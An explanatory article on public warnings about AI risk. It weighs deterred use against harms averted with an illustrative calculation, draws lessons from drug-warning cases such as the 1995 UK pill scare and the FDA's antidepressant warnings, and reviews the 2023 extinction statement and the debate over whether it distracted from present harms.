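# Public warnings about AI: deterrence, adoption and who should name the risk

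## What a public warning about AI can gain and lose

A public AI warning is a statement to a general audience that current or future artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause serious harm. Some warnings concern immediate harms, which AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased decisions, disinformation or lost jobs. Others concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Scientists, regulators, company heads and former employees of AI companies have issued such warnings, while other bodies, sometimes in the same government, have urged people to adopt AI.

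A strong public warning about AI can put people off uses that would help them, but a weak or missing one can leave the public and its lawmakers unprepared. A body that sees a danger therefore has to decide whether it should say so publicly, and whether it may stay silent if another body has already spoken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts and published in February 2026, describes a similar bind for policymakers and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly, so early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A warning commits a government to much less than a law does, but whoever issues it also has to choose before the evidence is conclusive.

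### Who hears it, and what it deters

Deterrence here means that a warning stops people from doing something, which can be either using AI or developing it recklessly. An accountant who reads about AI errors may go back to doing the work by hand. A company may hold back a new model until the tests are finished, because its directors fear the danger itself or the law that an alarmed legislature would pass. When the industry complains that warnings slow adoption, it means that they deter people and organisations from taking up AI systems and using them.

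For some immediate harms, the purpose of a warning is to deter use. An employer who drops a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants loses little. Deterring use does far less to reduce dangers from future systems. A teacher who stops asking a chatbot for lesson plans loses an hour or two a week, and no laboratory trains its next model more carefully as a result. A mass boycott would cut AI companies' revenue and might slow them, though it would hit careful and reckless companies alike. Short of that, a warning that reduces use while dangerous development continues deprives people of the benefits of AI without making them safer.

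Deterring development also has drawbacks. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that rules based on predicted harm keep companies, especially small new ones, out of the field, and that the public then goes without the products they would have made. This is a reason to warn about particular dangerous practices rather than AI in general.

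The effect of a public warning depends largely on who hears it. Users can do little about a dangerous model except avoid it. Employers choose tools for whole workforces and can demand safer ones. Voters can give or withhold support for rules, testing, pauses or other limits on AI. Lawmakers can write those limits into law, and developers can change what they build without waiting for anyone. Problems arise because a front-page headline reaches all of these groups at once.

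A warning to lawmakers need not reduce public use of AI. In late 2021, two researchers at Purdue University, working with an AI think tank, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar. The emails went to legislators, so they gave the public no reason to stop using AI. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some gave expert information, and one gave only background about the organisation. According to Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the stories raised engagement (clicks, registrations and attendance) by 30 percent over the background email, and expert information did about as well. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law responded more than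 others. However, engagement with an email is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and these emails were closer to briefings than to alarms.

A warning may lead employers to use more AI. On 7 April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called bank chiefs to a meeting about the cyber risks of Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. The meeting was private, but the press reported it within days, including Bloomberg Government in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A White House adviser then confirmed on television that the meeting was meant to make the banks aware of the risks, as Claims Journal reported in *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to consider whether leading AI models could strengthen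 their own defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that safety and risk have become a leading bottleneck to adoption, particularly with the rise of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If so, an employer who hears of a specific danger and sees someone fix it may adopt AI sooner than one who is only vaguely uneasy.

Even ordinary users who worry about AI may still use it. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, reported on a Pew Research poll in which US adults took a mostly negative view of AI while using it more than ever. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reported that Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, with people in wealthy countries with many daily users tending to fear more for the future. Such polls don't show how much more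 people would use AI if they worried less.

### A sum for deciding whether to speak

A simple comparison puts these considerations in order. A warning is worth giving when

**(probability that the danger is real) × (chance that the warning changes the outcome) × (loss avoided) > benefit lost through deterred use.**

The second factor is how often the warning would prevent harm if the danger is real. The right-hand side is a net figure, because someone who gives up an AI tool and does the job another way loses only the tool's advantage over the alternative.

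The numbers in this example are invented. A safety institute suspects that next year's AI models will help criminals shut down power grids, and it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. If it is, the institute thinks a public warning has a 2 percent chance of averting the attack by moving lawmakers to require tests before release. The attack would cost an estimated $500 billion, so the expected gain from the warning is 10% × 2% × $500 billion, or $1 billion. The institute also expects the warning to lead 1 million people to give up AI tools for a year, at a loss of $400 each, or $400 million in all. Because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, the institute should issue the warning.

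The table changes one quantity at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes (invented numbers) | Expected gain | Benefit lost | Worth giving? | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 million | $400 million | Yes | – |
| Probability of danger falls from 10% to 3% | $300 million | $400 million | No | 4% |
| Chance of changing the outcome falls from 2% to 0.5% | $250 million | $400 million | No | 0.8% |
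| Loss avoided falls from $500 billion to $100 billion | $200 million | $400 million | No | $200 billion |
| People deterred rise from 1 million to 3 million | $1,000 million | $1,200 million | No | 2.5 million |

Because the three factors on the left are multiplied, one very small factor can make a warning not worth giving. If the warning has no chance of changing what developers do, it loses $400 million, however likely or terrible the danger is. A very large potential loss can make up for a low probability. At $50 trillion, the institute would break even with a probability of only 0.04 percent, which is the arithmetic behind the argument that graver dangers need less evidence. The choice of audience matters just as much. Suppose the institute briefs a legislative committee, and only 20,000 people hear of it and give up their tools. The benefit lost is then $8 million, and the briefing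 would still break even if its chance of changing the outcome fell from 2 percent to 0.016 percent.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a similar calculation of how much a society should spend on making AI safer. He multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the size of the risk and by the value of life. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percent of its level, and the risk at 1 percent. He sets the value of life at 180 because US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 1.8 percent of national income. His fuller model gives 15.8 percent at its baseline values and 8.3 percent when the risk is half as large. Spending stops being worthwhile mainly when the risk is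 low and the spending does little to reduce it. Unlike this spending, a warning reduces no risk until somebody acts on it, and the chance that somebody will is the hardest of the quantities to estimate.

The comparison also helps decide whether a body that would prefer to keep quiet should speak. Once the institute has issued a warning, a ministry that promotes AI should count only the effects that its own warning would add. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a second warning from the ministry would raise the chance of averting the attack from 2 to 2.1 percent and deter another 500,000 users. It would gain $50 million and lose $200 million, so the ministry may reasonably leave the matter to the institute. If lawmakers would listen only to the ministry, and its warning raised the chance to 3 percent, the gain would be $500 million and staying silent would be a mistake. Denying the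 danger is different from not mentioning it, because a denial can undo the effect of the institute's warning.

### The price of a false alarm

In the example, there is a 90 percent chance that the danger does not exist, and the institute will eventually have to warn people about something else. Suppose that later warning has an expected gain of $2 billion, and that a false alarm now would make it one-fifth less effective. The expected loss is 90% × 1/5 × $2 billion, or $360 million. Adding the loss from deterred use brings the total to $760 million, still less than the $1 billion gain from warning now. If the false alarm halved the later warning's effect, the total would be $1.3 billion and the institute should not issue the warning. The loss and gain are equal when a false alarm makes the later warning one-third less effective. Silence can also damage credibility, because people will have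 less reason to listen next time if the danger is real and the institute said nothing. If silence also halved the later warning's effect, the 10 percent chance that the danger is real would add $100 million to the expected gain from warning now.

*Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) simulates how flood warnings affect public trust. In the model, trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood, and people prepare less when trust is low. After a decade with a run of false alarms, a severe flood did more damage than it would have if trust had no effect, even though forecasters had correctly warned of it. Even when preparing cost nothing, forecasters did best by not warning of the less likely floods. Sawada and colleagues call the lost trust an "implicit cost". It matters most where floods are rare, because forecasters there get few chances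 to regain trust, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone warning of a catastrophe that has never happened.

It is less clear whether real people behave like this. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false alarms was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average). In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Deaths are firmer evidence than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that a statistical model misses.

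Experiments suggest that false alarms modestly weaken people's response to later warnings. In one, participants deciding whether to salt icy roads were somewhat less likely to follow advice after a few extra false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Sawada and colleagues cite the same work as evidence against a cry-wolf effect because the difference was so small. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers moved aside more slowly after one false alarm, but a second made no further difference. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *Briefing note false alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness to limit the scepticism that false alarms can cause.

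None of this gives a figure for AI. People can tell within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but they may never be able to tell with an AI warning that has no date. An AI warning that prevents the harm also looks just like a false alarm afterwards.

### How researchers measure the effect of a message

Much of the evidence on AI warnings comes from survey experiments, which show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. For instance, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans and compared their beliefs, policy preferences and intentions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the message if it is larger than chance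 would produce. A control group sees no message or an irrelevant one. Without a control group, a difference between people who saw a frightening message and people who saw a reassuring one could mean that the first message alarmed people, that the second calmed them, or both.

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations. Suppose support for AI rules averages 60 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20. A message that lifts the average to 64 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) follows the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves the average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of the control group.

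The evidence is weakest where it relies on participants' reports, because many surveys record what people say they will do, and people often do less than they intend. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions and found that intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. In 11 exercise experiments that Conner and Norman review, the figures were 0.45 and 0.15. According to *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*, roughly half of the people who intend to take up a healthy behaviour fail to do so.

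Conner and Norman also report that attempts to make people do more of something have larger effects than attempts to make them do less. Most of these studies concern health, not software, but they suggest caution with any survey in which people who have just read a warning say they will use AI less. Such answers probably overstate how much the warning will reduce use. Promises to write to a representative warrant the same caution. Opinions about regulation warrant less, because politicians read polls and an opinion can matter even if the person who holds it does nothing more.

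## Drug warnings that put people off a useful treatment

Pharmacy and hospital records let researchers study what people did after a drug warning, rather than what they said they would do. Use of contraceptive pills, antidepressants and menopausal hormones, which help many people, fell after official warnings about them. Researchers have used the records to measure some of the harm, though they still disagree about how much there was in the case of antidepressants.

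### The British pill scare of 1995

In October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government on drug risks, warned about contraceptive pills containing one of two newer hormones, gestodene or desogestrel. Women on these "third-generation" pills appeared to have about twice the risk of a dangerous blood clot in a vein as women on older pills. The committee advised against the newer pills as a first choice. According to The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, an account from the official side, officials told women already taking them to finish their current course and see a doctor before it ran out. They added that pregnancy was far riskier than any pill.

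Many women stopped taking their pills immediately. Dobson (1996), in *Why do we have to turn a scare into a crisis?*, describes a 31-year-old economics adviser who threw her pills away after hearing the warning on the radio. Two months later she found she was pregnant, and she had an abortion. Thousands of other women stopped taking some of the most popular brands. Their doctors often knew no more than they did. Mansour and Szarewski (1999), in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, note that the regulator issued the warning before the scientific papers were published, and that many doctors heard the news before they received the regulator's letter.

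Estimates of the damage vary widely. In April 1996 Dobson put the number of resulting abortions at 3,000. ISGE, an international society of specialists in women's hormones, later reported that a 9 percent rise in UK abortions had been attributed to the scare. England and Wales alone had roughly 150,000 abortions a year at the time, so a rise of that size would mean more than 13,000 extra abortions. Dobson's figure is lower partly because it came only six months after the warning, and some of the 9 percent rise may have had other causes. New Statesman (2016) cites an estimated cost of £46 million for abortions and £21 million for maternity care, so a good number of women evidently gave birth. The Independent's *The risks of telling all* reports that after a similar scare abroad, contraceptive use and the abortion rate took five years to return to their old levels.

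### What "twice the risk" means

Relative risk is one group's rate of harm divided by another's. Absolute risk is the number of people harmed out of a given total, such as 10,000. "Twice the risk" is a relative figure, and a woman who hears only that cannot tell how large her own risk is.

The Independent reported that women on the newer pills had 1.5 clots per 10,000 a year and fewer than two deaths per 100,000, and that these rates were twice those on the older pills and half those in pregnancy. On these figures, the older pills caused 0.75 clots per 10,000 women a year, and the newer ones caused one more clot a year among about 13,300 women. However, the newspaper may have attached the 1.5 figure to the wrong pills, and if it was the rate for the older pills, every rate doubles.

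| Clots per 10,000 women a year | Older pills | Newer pills | Pregnancy | Relative risk, newer against older | One extra clot a year among |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If 1.5 is the rate for newer pills | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 13,300 women |
| If 1.5 is the rate for older pills | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6,700 women |

The relative risk is 2 in both rows, although the added risk is twice as large in the second. In the second row, one woman in 6,700 would have a clot in a year on the older pills, and two would on the newer pills. "Twice the risk" and "one more case among 6,700 women" describe the same fact, but few people would stop taking their pills if they heard it described the second way.

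On these figures, a woman who switched to an older pill halved her risk of a clot and still had reliable contraception, but a woman who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant doubled her risk.

The finding still deserved the regulator's attention, because a risk that is tiny for one woman can mean many cases across a population. More than 150 million women were taking the pill in 2019, according to *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*. If all of them took the newer pills rather than the older ones, the rates in the table would imply 11,250 to 22,500 extra clots a year. In France, *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* attributes 1,167 clots and nine premature deaths a year to third- and fourth-generation pills. *Pill scare*, a commentary in a medical journal, rightly calls for relative risk to be read correctly but goes too far in describing the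 absolute risk as "infinitely small".

Scientists kept arguing about whether the newer pills were more dangerous. By the end of 1998, according to *A Tale as Old as Time*, three major studies without industry funding had found a higher risk, and three sponsored by manufacturers had not. ISGE reports that a European review in 2013 concluded that the benefits of the pill still outweighed its risks. But the case against how officials handled the 1995 warning doesn't depend on that dispute, because women who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant were worse off even if the committee was right about the clots.

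The warning also lost officials some trust. The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* describes women who wondered which brand the experts would turn against next. In the same article, a commentator named Furedi argues that officials could have presented the research as good news. That might have kept more women on the pill, though too much reassurance also does harm, as British ministers learned in the beef crisis of the same decade.

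### Antidepressants and young Americans

Between 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued several warnings that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the labels of all antidepressants. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007.

The FDA had better evidence than most bodies that issue warnings. A panel of suicide experts reviewed reports from 23 trials that randomly assigned young people to an antidepressant or a placebo. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020), which defends the warning, reports that the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on the drugs. It also discusses a large publicly funded trial in which 10 of 109 adolescents on the antidepressant fluoxetine had a suicidal event, against 3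 of 112 on placebo. That is about 6 or 7 more in every 100, a far larger absolute difference than in the pill scare. However, nobody in the trials the panel reviewed died by suicide, and most of the events were thoughts rather than attempts.

The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely. Newspapers and television covered the story heavily, often with frightening headlines, and prescriptions fell. The best-known measurement of what followed comes from *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2014). The study used the records of 11 US health plans, which covered about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults in each quarter.

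Lu and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after an event with what earlier trends would have predicted. They estimated the trend from early 2000 to September 2003, extended it forward, and compared it with the records from 2005 to 2010. They left out the five quarters in between, when the FDA was issuing its warnings and coverage was most intense. The method allows for slow changes already under way, such as the steady growth in antidepressant use, but it cannot rule out the effects of another event at the same time.

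The health plans' records of suicide attempts were incomplete, so the researchers counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind, such as tranquillisers). The table gives their estimates for the second year after the warnings.

| Age group | Change in antidepressant use | Fewer people dispensed an antidepressant, per 100,000 | Change in poisonings | Extra poisonings per 100,000 |
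|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | 696 | +21.7% | 2 |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | 1,216 | +33.7% | 4 |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | 1,621 | +5.2% (could be chance) | 0.5 (could be chance) |

In all, there were about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. The number of suicides did not change in any age group.

Lu and colleagues included people over 30, whom the warnings did not concern, as a comparison group. Antidepressant use fell in this group anyway, and because more of them had been taking the drugs, their absolute drop was the largest in the table. A warning about one group of patients apparently deterred many others from treatment.

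When the FDA extended the warning in 2007, it also urged doctors and the public to consider the danger of leaving depression untreated. Lu and colleagues found no further sudden fall in use. Use among adolescents recovered somewhat after 2008 but stayed below its 2004 level. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that warnings about a common class of antidepressants had only a temporary effect in the Netherlands and Britain. Use of these drugs in the two countries doubled between 2000 and 2010.

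### Whether the warning caused harm

*The BMJ* published seven critical letters about the study, which its associate editor Peter Doshi summarised in *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014). Most of the dispute was about whether poisonings were a good measure of suicide attempts. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that most suicide attempts by young people do not involve psychotropic drugs and that most psychotropic drug poisonings are not suicide attempts. Accidental poisonings from stimulants had recently risen, so the increase might reflect drug misuse. The critics included Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who had helped to write the study that Lu and colleagues cited to support their measure. As Spielmans and colleagues recount, that study had found that about 80 percent of such poisonings were suicide attempts in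 British Columbia but only 67 percent in the United States. Lu and colleagues had quoted the Canadian figure for an American population. Barber and Miller also pointed to five other data sources that showed no increase in attempts or deaths.

In *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum* (2014), Lu, Simon and Soumerai conceded that poisoning was an "imperfect proxy" for suicide attempts. In three health systems with better records, they had found that poisonings accounted for between 30 and 60 percent of attempts, and that between 62 and 80 percent of poisonings among adolescents were deliberate overdoses. They argued that a measure that misses many attempts makes a change harder to detect but does not create one. They had also chosen their methods in advance, and the trend changed when the FDA issued its warnings.

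This is a fair answer to the complaint about missed attempts, as long as the share missed stayed about the same. Growing misuse of stimulants would also be more likely to produce a gradual rise than a sudden one. But some of the study's results fit poorly with the idea that lost treatment caused the poisonings. Antidepressant use fell more among adolescent girls (35 percent) than among boys (26 percent), yet poisonings roughly doubled among boys and hardly changed among girls. Young adults had the largest rise in psychotropic poisonings, but the count of their poisonings by drugs of any kind did not change.

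The two sides also described the fall in prescriptions differently. Lu and colleagues emphasised that adolescent use fell by 31 percent, while Spielmans and colleagues objected that it changed by less than one percentage point. Both are correct, because about 2.2 percent of adolescents would have received an antidepressant in a given quarter without the warnings, and about 1.5 percent did. The relative figure is more useful for judging deterrence, since it shows that nearly a third of the adolescents expected to receive an antidepressant did not receive one. For the harm that followed, the absolute figure of two extra poisonings per 100,000 gives a better sense of scale than a rise of 21.7 percent.

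Ten years later, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, published in *Health Affairs*. They found 34 studies and kept the 11 that met their standards for reducing bias. MDedge's *FDA Antidepressant Warnings Tied to Increase in Suicidality* reports that doctor visits and diagnoses for depression fell by 20 to 45 percent after the warnings, and antidepressant use fell by 20 to 50 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of young patients saw a doctor as often as the FDA recommended, the same as before the warnings. Three studies found sudden increases in poisonings or suicides. The reviewers concluded that the boxed warning may do more harm than good and that the FDA should reconsider it.

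The review is strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment, because several studies with millions of patients had similar results. It is weaker evidence on monitoring and suicide attempts. Only one study measured monitoring, and the reviewers urged caution about that result, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The evidence on suicide attempts uses the same disputed measure, and the review's lead author, Stephen Soumerai, also worked on the 2014 study. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026), a review of studies that follow individual patients, concludes that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among the young. If so, the lost treatment probably did adults some harm, but it remains uncertain how much the warnings harmed young people.

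Warnings can also be misstated. The US health secretary told Congress that these drugs carry a boxed warning about "suicidal, homicidal behavior", a claim Dawson and Pies call inaccurate.

In October 2026 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), nevertheless decided to make the warning about suicidal thoughts in antidepressant leaflets more prominent by putting it in a box, after patients and families complained that the existing information was unclear. The agency said that it did not aim to discourage use and that patients should speak to a health professional before stopping. It also plans a leaflet on benefits and risks, which patients will receive when they first discuss antidepressants with a professional. British women on the contraceptive pill were given similar advice not to stop abruptly in 1995, and many stopped anyway. This leaflet may work better, because patients will get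 it from someone who can answer questions.

### Taking a warning back

The FDA has now reversed one of its best-known warnings, on hormone therapy for the symptoms of menopause. In the early 2000s a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found a higher risk of breast cancer among women who took the hormones. The FDA added boxed warnings in 2003. Use dropped sharply, according to ABC News' *FDA removes 'black box' warning label on hormone replacement therapy for menopause* (2025).

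On 10 November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed text from more than 20 pills, patches and creams. It will drop the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia but keep one about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*. Officials argued that the old warnings rested on outdated research. The women in the trial were 63 on average, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025), so most were well past the age when menopause usually begins. The FDA now says that women who start treatment before 60 or soon after menopause begins have fewer fractures, less heart disease and lower death rates. The agency later reported that it had approved new labels for a first six products and that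 29 companies had proposed changes.

Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that some doctors thought the process behind the decision was flawed. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, which represents cancer doctors, responded that people who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that act on the whole body, because the cancer may return (quoted in Consultant360). An announcement that the old warning was exaggerated could lead some of these patients to think it no longer applies to them.

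The FDA estimates that millions of women avoided hormone therapy out of fear. This is weaker evidence than the antidepressant studies, because the agency was defending its decision to withdraw the boxed warning, and some women would have stopped treatment after news of the trial even without that warning. The FDA took 22 years to withdraw the outdated warning, and by then many women who could have benefited had passed the age at which starting treatment is safest.

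### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FDA could work out both the relative and the absolute risk of suicidal events on antidepressants because trials had measured how often they occurred on the drugs and on placebo. Nobody can run such a trial on a catastrophe that would happen only once. A scientist who warns of existential risk from AI may offer a probability, but it is based on judgement rather than a count of cases, so the advice to "give the absolute risk" is much harder to follow. That advice is more practical for immediate harms, such as the share of a chatbot's medical answers that are wrong.

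People put off AI also probably lose less than people put off these drugs. Women who stopped taking the pill risked an unplanned pregnancy, and patients who went without antidepressants risked untreated depression, whereas most people who give up an AI tool can still do the task another way. The exception is anyone who depends on AI for something as important, such as medical advice they cannot get elsewhere. The drug cases do give reason to expect that a warning about one kind of AI will put some people off other kinds, since the FDA's warnings about antidepressants for young patients also put off some older adults.

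The most important difference between the risks of the pill and those of advanced AI is who bears them. A woman who takes the pill gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, so with accurate figures she can weigh the two and choose for herself. If she switches to a safer pill, her risk falls at once. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who do not use it, and they cannot escape a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI systems by avoiding chatbots.

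## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracted

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the best-known public warning about AI, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They did not estimate the relative or absolute risk of extinction or when it might happen, and they proposed no law or other remedy.

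Critics objected within days of the statement that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harms AI was already causing. Two political scientists later tested this claim on 10,800 people and found little sign of such a distraction. The attention of governments and funders is harder to test. No experiment can settle another part of the dispute, which is how much evidence a warning of extinction needs before it deserves a hearing.

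### Who signed and who did not

The statement followed a spring of anxiety about AI. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most advanced systems. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, left Google to warn about the dangers of AI. Others in the industry had shared such fears only in private, and HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* describes the statement as a "coming-out" for some of them. According to the same article, the statement was so short because Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted experts who disagreed about the specifics to be able to sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, more than twice as long as the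 statement, about how difficult it can be to voice concern about the most severe risks.

Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also lists the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology signed too, as did a former president of Estonia.

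The same press release points out that Meta's leaders had not signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A missing name does not prove a refusal, because the Center may never have asked. The computer scientist Andrew Ng disagreed publicly a week later. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, he wrote that he respected some signatories but did not understand their fear, and he asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

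The statement's brevity won it many signatures but left its meaning open. One signatory could put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand this century while another expected it within ten years. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan criticised this vagueness the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They asked whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the executives should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. If not, they found it hard to see why AI belonged beside a pandemic that was still going on and a nuclear threat that the war in Ukraine had made imminent. They also noted that the statement left out climate change.

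This is a fair complaint about the comparison, but it leaves out dangers that are some years away and take years to prepare for. Hendrycks had this kind of danger in mind when he said in the press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.

### The critics' case

In June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* made the charge of distraction in an editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing damage. The editorial called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

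Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI labour at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms with identifiable victims: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Companies also pay contractors poorly to label disturbing material so that chatbots won't reproduce it. Hanna and Bender argue that AI companies publish research that outsiders cannot check, people who fear extinction cite it, and regulators turn from these harms to imaginary scenarios. Their main example is a summer 2023 meeting, after which AI executives gave President Biden voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call "toothless".

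Neither piece explains why a person or a government could not worry about both kinds of harm. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by the AI researchers Lajoie and Sridhar and two colleagues, argues that institutions have limited attention as well as limited money, and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society can fix on one subject. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* suggests why companies might welcome this fixation. Around the time Altman signed the statement, he also suggested that planned European rules might force OpenAI to leave Europe. Those rules dealt with present concerns such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI, which are harder for a company to face than a speculative future.

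The charge returned in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Lennard (2026) does not claim to know whether the executives are sincere. She argues that, either way, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Two days later, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) repeated the charge of distraction and added that such warnings are a form of advertising.

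Critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and that this suits the companies. The second claim does not fit every company. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and in November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used the critics' own argument when he said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges. A company may prefer to discuss present harms if it faces rules about future models, or the distant future if it faces rules about copyright. Hendrycks, one of the statement's organisers, did mention present harms in the press release, including misinformation and malicious use, but far more people read the 22-word statement, which mentions neither.

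Müller and Spielkamp make a milder criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object that both those who promise salvation and those who predict catastrophe fail to address who is responsible for what AI does.

### What Americans thought in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled US adults about the statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after it appeared, and found that 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. In a follow-up survey with new participants, 31 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted the reasons they gave into categories. Some people gave more than one reason, and others gave none that fitted.

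| Reason for disagreeing, 2023 | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

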